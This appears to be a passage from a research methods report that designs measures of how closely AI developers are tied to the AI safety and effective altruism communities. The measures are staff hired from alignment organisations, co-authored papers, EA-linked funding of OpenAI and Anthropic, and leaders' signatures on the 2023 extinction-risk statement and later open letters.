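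| OpenAI | Brundage, 2018 to 2024 | Total number, including anyone now in post |
| Google DeepMind | Dafoe, from 2021 | Total number; his current role |
| Microsoft | One former scholar of the Centre for the Governance of AI | Total number, and whether she works with the group that trains models |
| Meta | Unknown | Everything; the entry is not zero |
| Amazon | Unknown | Everything; the entry is not zero |
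| xAI | Hendrycks as adviser, from 2023 | Whether he still advises; number of staff |

These entries show that a tie existed, but they are not enough to rank the developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind get more attention from people who write about AI safety, so their appointments are easier to find. A cut-off of "at least one senior person from an alignment organisation" would partly measure how much attention a developer gets.

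### People whom the count puts in the wrong place

Some developers train their own safety researchers. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its Fellows programme since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on safety projects that Anthropic staff propose and supervise, and over 35% of those in past cohorts then joined the company full-time to work on safety. If nearly all of the 200 had finished, about 70 would have joined. None of them would count, because Anthropic is not on the list of alignment organisations, but a competitor that hired 70 people from MATS would get a very high score.

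A study of outside influence should still leave out the fellows, since Anthropic's own researchers mentored them. They belong in a separate column, because they are some evidence of how much safety work a company wants done. A short stay can also have a lasting effect. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from only a few examples, and Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to its more dangerous models.

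Some training at outside organisations is given by AI developers' own employees. MATS is independent, but its mentors include Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A fellow who spends a summer with Conmy and then joins DeepMind counts as coming from an alignment organisation, but learned the work from a DeepMind employee. The mentor may also have secured the job, since 21 people in the 2025 survey said they got a reference from their mentor through MATS. If a fellow's mentor worked for the company that later hired the fellow, the coder should flag the tie as mutual.

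Alumni of these programmes also differ from other recruits before they start. In the 2024 survey, 30% told MATS they would have taken part without a stipend. People this committed might well have reached a developer's safety team by another route. The tie is still real, but the number of alumni at a developer cannot show how much the programme contributed.

A count of current staff can understate a developer's ties to the safety community when people leave but their work remains. When Brundage left OpenAI, the count fell by one, but any procedures he had helped write stayed behind. A developer could lose every such employee and still run the tests they built. The coder can guard against this by recording both the number of these staff employed on the chosen date and the number who had ever worked there by then. The second figure never falls, so it favours older companies, and someone who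 left after a month adds as much to it as someone who stayed for six years. A gap between the two figures is a reason to look at what the people who left did.

### Co-authorship as a substitute

Research papers avoid some of these problems because they are public and dated, and they list the affiliations of people who have no profile. A coder could collect each developer's safety papers and calculate the share with at least one author at an alignment organisation.

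Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, show how to collect a company's safety papers. They gathered 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned a paper to a company if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They counted DeepMind without Google Brain, Google's other AI group, until the two merged in April 2023, and counted the combined laboratory after that.

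Delaney and colleagues wanted to find out what companies research, so a study of ties would need to change their method. Their first-author rule excludes a paper led by someone at METR with a co-author at OpenAI, unless OpenAI posts it on its own site, even though such a paper is the sort of link the coder is looking for. Authors in any position should count. The collection also covers only three of the seven developers, so someone would have to gather papers from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Delaney and colleagues had to correct an early version because faulty code had left out relevant papers, which is a good reason to check a sample by hand.

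If co-authorship and staff counts ranked the three developers in the same order, that would prove little. Three developers can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated measures would give the same ranking one time in six.

Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citations as a sign of collaboration because they think co-authors engage fully with each other's research. But in their data on safety and ethics researchers, 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Links between developers and alignment organisations may be just as concentrated. Suppose a developer has published 30 safety papers, 6 of them with outside co-authors from the list, which gives a share of 20%. If one employee wrote 5 of those 6, the share without that employee's papers is 1 in 25, or 4%. The coder should repeat the calculation without the papers of each developer's best-connected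 author and report both results.

The result also depends on which sources the coder searches. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added them from the websites of laboratories and researchers, because new safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts. In the 2024 MATS survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post, which supports the wider search. Even with a complete collection, the coder needs a rule for which affiliation counts when a researcher gives more than one. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, gives both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

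Contamination is a more serious problem, because the same paper can be evidence of a tie and an instance of the testing that the tie is supposed to explain. This happens when METR and a developer test a model together and publish the results. Nine of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected were about safety evaluations, which they define as assessing whether a system has dangerous capabilities. Dropping all evaluation papers removes the overlap, but it also removes the collaborations that are most likely to have influenced testing.

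A developer can also hire many people from alignment organisations and publish nothing. Delaney and colleagues note that companies have commercial reasons to keep some safety research secret, and that some never write it up. A developer without safety papers should therefore be marked "unknown" for co-authorship, as it would be after a failed staff search. Co-authored papers show that two groups worked together, but not which one influenced the other, so the codebook entry for direction should read "mutual". A high co-authorship score is weaker evidence of a route into the company than even a short list of people hired from outside.

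## Money from funders linked to effective altruism

A developer that has hired nobody from an alignment organisation may still have taken money from people close to the safety community. An investor can have votes, a board seat or only informal influence over the chief executive, and a donor can attach conditions to a grant. Effective altruists paid for much of the community's work, so a researcher can check whether the same funders also backed the developer. Companies announce their investors and foundations publish their grants, so these ties are easier to find than career histories.

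### Deciding who is EA-linked

An EA-linked funder is a donor or investor publicly associated with effective altruism. The coder should record the evidence for that association, and its date, before looking at what the funder invested in. Good evidence includes large gifts to the movement's organisations, a job at one of them, or the funder's own statements about the association. A journalist's description is acceptable if nothing better exists.

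Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, clearly counts as a funder linked to effective altruism. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that calls him "deeply involved in the effective altruism movement" and the biggest funder of non-profits devoted to AI safety. Open Philanthropy also counts, since most of its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, as does Sam Bankman-Fried, who backed the FTX Future Fund.

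Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is harder to classify. He has financed AI safety projects for years and supports the AI Safety Fund connected with the Frontier Model Forum, but paying for safety research does not make someone an effective altruist. There is a good argument for including him anyway, because the aim is to measure ties to the safety community and he is one of its main donors. The codebook should then name the category "EA-linked or a major safety donor" rather than count him as EA-linked.

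A wider rule would also count other people, most importantly Elon Musk. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk. In 2022 he said that a book by William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, closely matched his philosophy. If that makes him an EA-linked funder, xAI scores as highly as Anthropic because he founded it. Requiring several large gifts to alignment or effective altruist organisations in the five years before an investment would probably exclude Musk and keep Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. This threshold is arbitrary, so the coder should also report the scores without it.

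Funders can also be hard to track because their names vary. Anthropic lists one early backer as "James McClave" in one announcement and "Jim McClave" in the next. Another early backer, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, so a coder who searches only for current names will miss it.

### What to record about the money

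Grants and equity need separate columns. A grant runs out, and it normally gives the donor no claim on the organisation. Equity lasts until the owner sells it, and it gives the owner a share of any profits and sometimes votes. A large investor can also negotiate for extras such as a board seat or the right to see confidential accounts.

For each payment, the coder records the amount, the date, the funder's share of that funding round and any control rights. A round is a single sale of shares to a group of investors. Companies usually publish the round's total and the names of the leading investors, but not how much each investor paid. If only the total is known, the coder can set an upper limit on the EA-linked amount by assuming that EA-linked investors paid all of it.

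These records can produce three different values:

- "Ever funded" is 1 if an EA-linked funder has ever given or invested money, and 0 otherwise.
- The share of money raised divides EA-linked money by everything the developer has raised from outside.
- The current holding is the percentage of the company that EA-linked funders own on the chosen date.

An early investor's percentage of a company can shrink as the company raises more money, a process called dilution. In a hypothetical example, an EA-linked investor puts in the first $10 million and receives 20% of the shares. The company then holds three more funding rounds, and in each it issues new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged company. The investor buys none of them. Existing owners keep 80% of their previous percentage each time, so the investor ends with 20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 10.24%.

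| Round | New money | Ever funded | E's share of all money raised | E's holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | $100 million | 1 | 9.1% | 16% |
| 3 | $1 billion | 1 | 0.9% | 12.8% |
| 4 | $5 billion | 1 | 0.2% | 10.2% |

E's holding falls by about half, while E's share of the money raised falls by a factor of about 600, because E bought shares early, when they were cheap. With a cut-off of 10%, the company would count as strongly tied after round 4 if measured by E's current holding, but as weakly tied since round 2 if measured by E's share of the money raised. E's stake has grown from $10 million to about $2.6 billion, so E may care more about the company's profits than at the start. If E now sells everything, the holding drops to zero but "ever funded" stays at 1.

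Counting any past funding makes sense if early backers shape a company while it is small and its habits then persist. If owners instead influence decisions through votes and meetings, it makes more sense to count only current holdings. The share of money raised would matter if a developer feared losing a funder, which is plausible for a small non-profit but implausible for a company with hundreds of investors.

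### OpenAI and its 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no equity to sell, and the grant was for general support. It also came with an unusual control right, under which Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. In early 2018 OpenAI listed four directors, so Karnofsky had a quarter of the votes.

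Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI could easily enter a dataset three times. It appears on both Open Philanthropy's website and that of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The New York Times report also mentions that Moskovitz donated to OpenAI early on, which probably refers to the same money. The date is also easy to get wrong. Karnofsky put the grant in 2016 in an interview included in the EA Forum discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, but Open Philanthropy's page dates from March 2017. The coder should rely on that page rather than on recollections.

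The grant's apparent importance depends on which funding is counted. OpenAI has since said that its non-profit received roughly $130 million in donations, of which the grant was about 23%. Including Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 lowers the grant's share to under 3%.

People disagreed from the start about what the grant had bought. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money was insignificant to OpenAI, which mainly gained the approval of a respected safety funder. If he was right, the grant is evidence that OpenAI influenced the community at least as much as the community influenced OpenAI. Now that OpenAI's total donations are known, the money looks more significant than he assumed, but the approval may still have been valuable.

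In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, another EA Forum discussion, one contributor recalls that Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to take part, not selling a board seat to secure its money. A commenter there says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is "pretty tough" to establish what a single director changed. This difficulty applies to board seats in general, because the minutes are private and the result of a vote doesn't show whether a director persuaded colleagues beforehand.

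Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the grant had run out. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days and Toner left. Her seat is better recorded as a personnel tie than a funding tie, because Open Philanthropy was no longer paying OpenAI.

### DeepMind's early investors

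DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Tallinn was among its first investors, along with Musk and Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund. Google bought the whole company in 2014, which ended Tallinn's direct stake more than a decade before the models a researcher would want to study.

Google DeepMind therefore scores 1 on "ever funded" if Tallinn counts, and 0 on current holding. The 1 is debatable because Tallinn invested before effective altruism took its name in late 2011, so calling him an EA-linked funder applies a later label to an earlier decision. The wider rule that includes major safety donors handles the case better, if the coder can show that Tallinn was already such a donor when he invested.

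### Anthropic from first round to stock market

Anthropic is the best-documented and most disputed case. In early 2021, Amodei approached Tallinn and other potential investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn led the first round, a $124 million Series A. Anthropic named Moskovitz, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as other participants.

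Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B in 2022, when it had around 40 employees. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round, and about $500 million of it, or 86%, came from his company, FTX. The other investors Anthropic listed included Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its stake in Anthropic passed to an estate whose duty was to repay creditors. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A coder should end this tie to effective altruism in 2022, when Bankman-Fried lost control of the stake, because the estate's administrators had no reason to promote AI safety. Even before the bankruptcy, he had little control over Anthropic. Amodei has said that the company gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

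Moskovitz had more access, as a board observer who could take part in meetings but not vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit to avoid profiting from it personally. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. The coder can date the transfer but cannot tell who now controls the shares or whether the non-profit still has them all.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) has made its largest owners public. The company announced on 20 November 2026 that the offering had closed, at $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4%. An earlier filing had projected 14.7% and 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final figures exclude extra shares that the underwriters bought, which reduce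 both percentages slightly. The codebook entry should name the version of the filing as well as its date.

Filings of this kind are much less useful for finding small holders. Apart from directors, senior managers and people selling in the offering, US rules generally require a company to name only those who own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. In *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) values the company at around $1.1 trillion and notes that no venture capital firm owns more than 5%. At that valuation, 5% of the company is $55 billion, so an EA-linked investor could hold billions of dollars of Anthropic shares without appearing in the table of principal owners. Tallinn is evidently still an investor, since Dina (2026) described him as one on 6 December in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, but the size of his stake is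 unknown.

It is easier to put an upper limit on the share of money raised. If EA-linked investors had supplied every dollar of the first two rounds, their total would be $704 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money Anthropic had raised before the IPO at $141 billion. The upper limit therefore fell from 100% at the end of 2022 to about 0.5% by October 2026. The IPO and a concurrent private share sale added about $117 billion after costs, which lowers the limit to below 0.3%.

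### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The other four developers are harder to score. If a search finds no money from funders linked to effective altruism, the coder can record only "none found", with the places and date of the search, and the codebook treats that as unknown. Recording "none" would require a complete list of the developer's funders.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are listed companies that fund their models largely from their own revenue. Thousands of effective altruists presumably own shares in them through pension funds, but these holdings are not meaningful ties, because the buyers pay other shareholders rather than the company. The rule should count only money that the developer itself received, as a grant or in exchange for new shares. A search of the companies' filings could then support a limited finding, such as "no EA-linked holder above 5%".

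Meta needs a further rule because Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding Facebook and may well still own Meta shares. If he does, a coder who applied "current holding" literally would mark Meta as tied to effective altruism, even though he received his founding stake years before the movement existed. Coders should use a separate column for shares that people received for starting a company, including those of Anthropic's founders.

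xAI raised money privately from 2023 until SpaceX took it over, and private companies need not publish a full list of investors. A search of press reports can only end in "none found". If Musk himself counts as EA-linked, the entry changes to 1 without any search at all.

| Developer | EA-linked money on record | Control rights | Ever funded | Current holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million grant, 2017 | One board seat, until 2021 | 1 | Unknown; the grant gave no shares |
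| Google DeepMind | Tallinn's early investment | Unknown | 1 if Tallinn counts | 0 since 2014 |
| Anthropic | Series A (2021) and Series B (2022) | Moskovitz as observer; FTX without votes | 1 | Above 0; size unknown |
| Microsoft | Not yet checked | Not yet checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Moskovitz's founding stake, which does not count | Not yet checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Not yet checked | Not yet checked | Unknown | Unknown |
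| xAI | Musk's own money, under a loose rule only | Musk's control, under the same rule | Unknown, or 1 if Musk counts | Unknown |

### The argument over what Anthropic's early money means

Some critics treat Anthropic's first investors as proof that effective altruism still steers the company. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, linked Anthropic to a network of groups that effective altruists fund. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused the company of hiding behind the movement's rhetoric. Anthropic's leaders have played down the connection. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated.

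Anthropic's voting rights in 2026 do little to support the critics' view. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Ordinary shares have the other 49.9%, and the shares held mainly by business partners have no general vote. Zinner explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. An investor with 2% of the ordinary shares would have about 1% of the general vote, and all the ordinary shareholders together could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

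Outside investors may have had more power before the IPO. Weinberg and Pau reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the founders had no extra votes in that period and owned relatively small stakes. But of the three best-known EA-linked investors, FTX had no votes, Moskovitz could only observe, and Tallinn's voting terms are not public.

EA-linked investors led Anthropic's first two funding rounds before September 2023, when the company published its first policy on testing for dangerous capabilities. This money counts under the rule that a tie must exist a year before the decision. Daniela Amodei's remark was about how she describes herself, so it can be sincere without bearing on who funded the company early on. Effective altruists funded Anthropic at the beginning, but they do not control it through their investments.

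Influence without votes is harder to rule out. A chief executive may listen to an investor who calls, particularly at a company of 40 people. But the most visible recent requests have failed. Moskovitz said in November 2026 that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing", and Tallinn told the BBC soon afterwards that AI training "needs to stop". Anthropic had just raised a record sum, much of it for more computing power. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic would lose its business if it stopped training, so the failure of these requests doesn't rule out influence over smaller ones, such as a request for one more round of biological tests.

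The founders' own beliefs may also explain both the funding and the later testing, since it was Amodei who approached Tallinn. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells co-founder Jared Kaplan's story about a car journey he and Amodei took as doctoral students. They spent it discussing how to find the charities that "could do the most good", which is close to effective altruism's central question.

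If the founders count as EA-linked, people linked to the movement have a majority of the general vote. That would be a much stronger tie than any the early investors had, but a measure of funding misses it because founders do not fund a company in the usual sense. However, the anecdote about Kaplan is weak evidence for counting the founders as EA-linked, and interest in effective charity is older and more common than the movement.

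### Money from the developer to the community

Anthropic's rise in value has also created a large flow of money in the opposite direction. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of its staff take part in a share-donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. Shareholders bear part of the cost. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic recorded a non-cash expense for the gifts.

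Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the IPO price. The company's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Money in donor-advised funds may take longer to reach charities, because these charitable accounts have no annual payout requirement.

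Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, since charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for it too. Even a small fraction would change the field. One per cent of the employees' pledges, excluding the matching shares, is $230 million, more than Coefficient Giving has given to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024.

These gifts belong in the codebook's column for ties out of the developer, dated from when the charity receives the money, not when it is pledged. They could make the staff count harder to interpret. If Anthropic's employees became major donors to an alignment organisation that also evaluates Claude, a researcher who later moved from that organisation to Anthropic would be joining people who had helped pay her salary. The coder should mark that tie as mutual.

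## Signatures on the 2023 statement on extinction risk

A developer's leaders decide whether to do the testing an investor asks for. The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 is the best-known public record of what such leaders believe about catastrophic risk.

### What people signed

The signatories declare in 22 words that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence doesn't specify what the danger is, how to reduce it or who should do so. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted these questions left open. He told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the details.

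Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The statement then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, and the Center for AI Safety verified signatories by email or personal contact. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. If he was right, many of the signatories already held these beliefs before May 2023.

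### Three coding rules

The Center for AI Safety's page showed only fifty names in January 2026, so a coder needs an older copy. A copy from October 2024 has several hundred names, nearly all with a job title and employer.

Under the simplest rule, a developer scores 1 if its chief executive signed. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis did, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score 1. The chief executives of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon did not sign, and neither did Elon Musk. Google DeepMind's score depends on whether the coder scores laboratories or parent companies. Hassabis runs the laboratory, but Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, did not sign, so if parent companies were scored, only two developers would get a 1 instead of three.

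A looser rule, which accepts any executive or co-founder, adds Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, both signed, as did Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu of xAI. The rule should count only people who worked for the developer when they signed. Otherwise it would credit Meta with the signature of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook but had left years earlier and signed as head of the software company Asana. The rule should also define "executive", because one Meta employee on the longer list is a director of marketing science, who would not count if the definition started at vice-president.

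The third rule counts staff who signed. The Center for AI Safety's October 2024 copy of the statement lists about 64 signatories from Google DeepMind, 29 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, 6 from Microsoft, 2 each from Meta and xAI, and none from Amazon. About twenty more came from other parts of Google. Neither of Meta's two signatories is a senior leader.

Google DeepMind has the most signatures, 64, but probably not the highest share of staff who signed. Anthropic has 15, so its share is higher if DeepMind had more than about 4.3 times as many employees in 2023. That is very likely, since Anthropic was then only two years old. Microsoft's six signatories are a negligible share of its more than 200,000 employees.

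A developer's classification depends on the cut-off as well as the number of signatures. If one signature is enough, six of the seven developers are strongly tied and Amazon is weakly tied. If the cut-off is ten, the result is the same as under the chief-executive rule.

The codebook counts an absent name as zero. That is reasonable for chief executives, because the Center is unlikely to have left them out, but it is too strong for ordinary staff, because the stored copy of the list ends at a button for showing more names. The trade publication CIO Dive reported when the statement came out that nobody from Amazon had signed, which supports a zero for Amazon's leaders. The entry for Amazon's staff should read "none found".

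The signature measure also counts some of the same people as the staff measure, so the two will agree to some extent for that reason alone. Miles Brundage, Allan Dafoe and Evan Hubinger all signed the statement, and all came to their developers from alignment organisations.

### People who change employers

The Center doesn't generally update the job titles on its list. In January 2026 the page still listed Mustafa Suleyman as head of the start-up Inflection AI, although he had moved to Microsoft in 2024. It also listed Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and John Schulman at OpenAI, which all three had left. A coder can count each signature toward the firm where the person worked when they signed, or toward the person's current firm.

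The two xAI signatures are hard to date. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from 31 May 2023 lists neither Babuschkin nor Wu, and Musk launched xAI that July. Babuschkin and Wu probably signed between the launch and October 2024, though they may have signed earlier and later asked for their listed job titles to be updated. Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI may explain the signatures, in which case they reflect a tie that the staff measure already records.

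Under the executive rule, the scores of xAI and Meta reverse depending on whether signatures stay with the firm or follow the person. If they stay with the firm, xAI scores 1 and Meta scores 0. But by July 2026, Babuschkin and Wu had left xAI, and Dawn Song, who had signed as a Berkeley professor, was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a later statement by employees of AI companies, lists her new job. If signatures follow the person, Meta therefore scores 1, and a coder can find no signature for xAI.

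Suleyman's move to run Microsoft's AI division could change Microsoft's score under the chief-executive rule, but the company scores 1 under the executive rule either way. A coder who accepts Hassabis as the chief executive for Google DeepMind has good reason to accept Suleyman for Microsoft, at least for the models his division trains.

The 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, can also be used to trace some of the ordinary staff. akrolsmir's plain-text copy gives employers for 867 named signatories. Matching those names against the 2023 list shows that eight people who signed for OpenAI or Google DeepMind in 2023 worked at Anthropic in 2026, including Jan Leike and James Bradbury. Joseph Carlsmith, who signed while at Open Philanthropy, was also at Anthropic by then. None of the matched signatories moved from Anthropic to another company.

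These nine arrivals raise Anthropic's count from 15 to 24, provided none of its original signatories has left. OpenAI loses eight people, four to Anthropic plus Sutskever, Murati, Schulman and Brundage, and gains one from Google, so its count falls from 29 to 22, below Anthropic's. These totals are rough because the matching misses anyone who changed jobs and did not sign again in 2026.

Even this count leaves out people who oversee a developer without working for it. Two of Anthropic's four trustees, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Neil Buddy Shah, signed in 2023 as heads of other organisations.

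| Developer | Chief executive signed | Executive or co-founder, signature stays with firm | Executive or co-founder, signature follows person to July 2026 | Staff on the October 2024 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | None found | None found |
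| xAI | 0 | 1 | None found | 2 |

Following the person is better for a study of testing, because a belief can affect a decision only while the person who holds it is there to argue for it, and people signed this statement as individuals, without committing their employers. However, the measure then partly duplicates the staff count, so a coder who uses both should report how many people appear in each.

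### Whether signing meant anything

Critics called the statement marketing. A company that warns that its technology could end humanity is also advertising how powerful that technology is. Established companies can also bear the cost of regulation more easily than newcomers, so they may gain from rules that such warnings encourage. Altman's conduct that month gave the critics some support. He had told the US Senate that AI needed regulation, then said in Europe that OpenAI would leave the European Union if its rules went too far. He reversed himself two days later, CIO Dive noted.

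Many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. That is a fair defence of the statement, but it doesn't help to judge the companies. A chief executive gave up very little by signing, since the statement required nothing of anyone in particular.

If signing was easy, refusing to sign was informative. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of leaders who worry about extinction would sign if asked, and that 60% of those who don't worry would also sign, for the publicity. A signature would then multiply the odds that a leader is worried by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), while a refusal would multiply the odds that a leader is not worried by 4 (0.4/0.1).

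This works only if the organisers asked everyone to sign. If they reached just half of the leaders in each group, 55% of the worried leaders and 70% of the others would be missing from the list. A missing name would then multiply the odds that a leader is not worried by only about 1.3 (0.70/0.55), which is close to no evidence.

It therefore matters whether the Center approached the companies whose leaders did not sign. Readers raised this question when the statement came out, and some wondered whether certain companies forbid their staff to sign such statements. Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the Center had convinced major industry figures to go public, so it approached at least some of them, but there is no public record of whom it asked.

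The evidence is strongest for Meta. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, had often publicly dismissed fears of extinction, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted his and Meta's absence from the signatories on the day of publication. The statement also eventually reached at least two Meta employees. There is no comparable evidence for Amazon, whose leaders may never have seen the statement.

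Musk didn't sign the May statement, but he can't have been unconcerned, because in March 2023 he had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. According to Roose, few people at the leading AI companies signed that letter. A signature on it is stronger evidence than one on the May statement because the pause would have required a sacrifice. But Musk was the only one of the seven chief executives to sign it, and he launched xAI four months later, so a coder who used the letter would class xAI as the only strongly tied developer.

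The May statement spread through personal contacts, so a leader who knew nobody in the safety community was less likely to receive it. This is less of a flaw in a measure of ties than in a measure of belief, because an invitation to sign is evidence of contact. Signatures also have a clear advantage over the other forms of evidence about cooperation because signing involves no testing, and the codebook entry for contamination is "no".

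### Later statements

Later open statements can help check whether the 2023 signatories kept their beliefs, but the demands in each were different. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the signatories wanted the ban to stay until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported doing it.

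The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff members from Anthropic, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI among the signatories, but nobody from the three companies' leadership. It found no signatories from Meta or xAI. The institute was grading companies on their support for its own campaign, though a count of names leaves little room for bias.

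The 2025 figures don't show that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have changed their minds since 2023. A leader can think that extinction is a serious risk and still refuse to call for a ban on what his company is trying to build, perhaps because he believes a more careless competitor would build it instead. The figures measure willingness to give something up, and all the developers' leaders look alike on that measure.

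Another call in 2025 was for governments to agree on red lines, limits that AI must never cross. Its list of *Individual Signatories* includes employees of Google and Anthropic. One of them, Rif Saurous of Google, had signed the 2023 statement and signed again in July 2026, so his concern lasted. A coder could look for other people who signed repeatedly, because repeated signatures are better evidence of a settled belief than a single one.

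*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, drew far more support inside the companies. Its signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they do not ask any company to slow down now.

| Developer | Staff who signed in October 2025 | Staff who signed by 28 July 2026 | A senior signatory in July 2026 |
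|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 191, from all of Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer |
| Microsoft | Not coded | 1 | None found |
| Meta | 0 | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |
| Amazon | Not coded | 1 | None found |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

Under the chief-executive rule, only Anthropic scores 1 in 2026. The rule is harsh on OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, endorsed the statement as a company. Altman did not sign, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Under the executive rule, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta score 1, and Microsoft and xAI lose the scores they had in 2023.

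For 2026, Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) also relays estimates of the share of staff who signed, calculated by dividing signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn: 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The three companies rank in the same order by number of signatures, whereas in 2023 Google DeepMind had the most and Anthropic the fewest. The 2026 total rose quickly, from 1,134 in the first day's copy to the 1,324 that Willison recorded, so a coder should record the date of the copy used.

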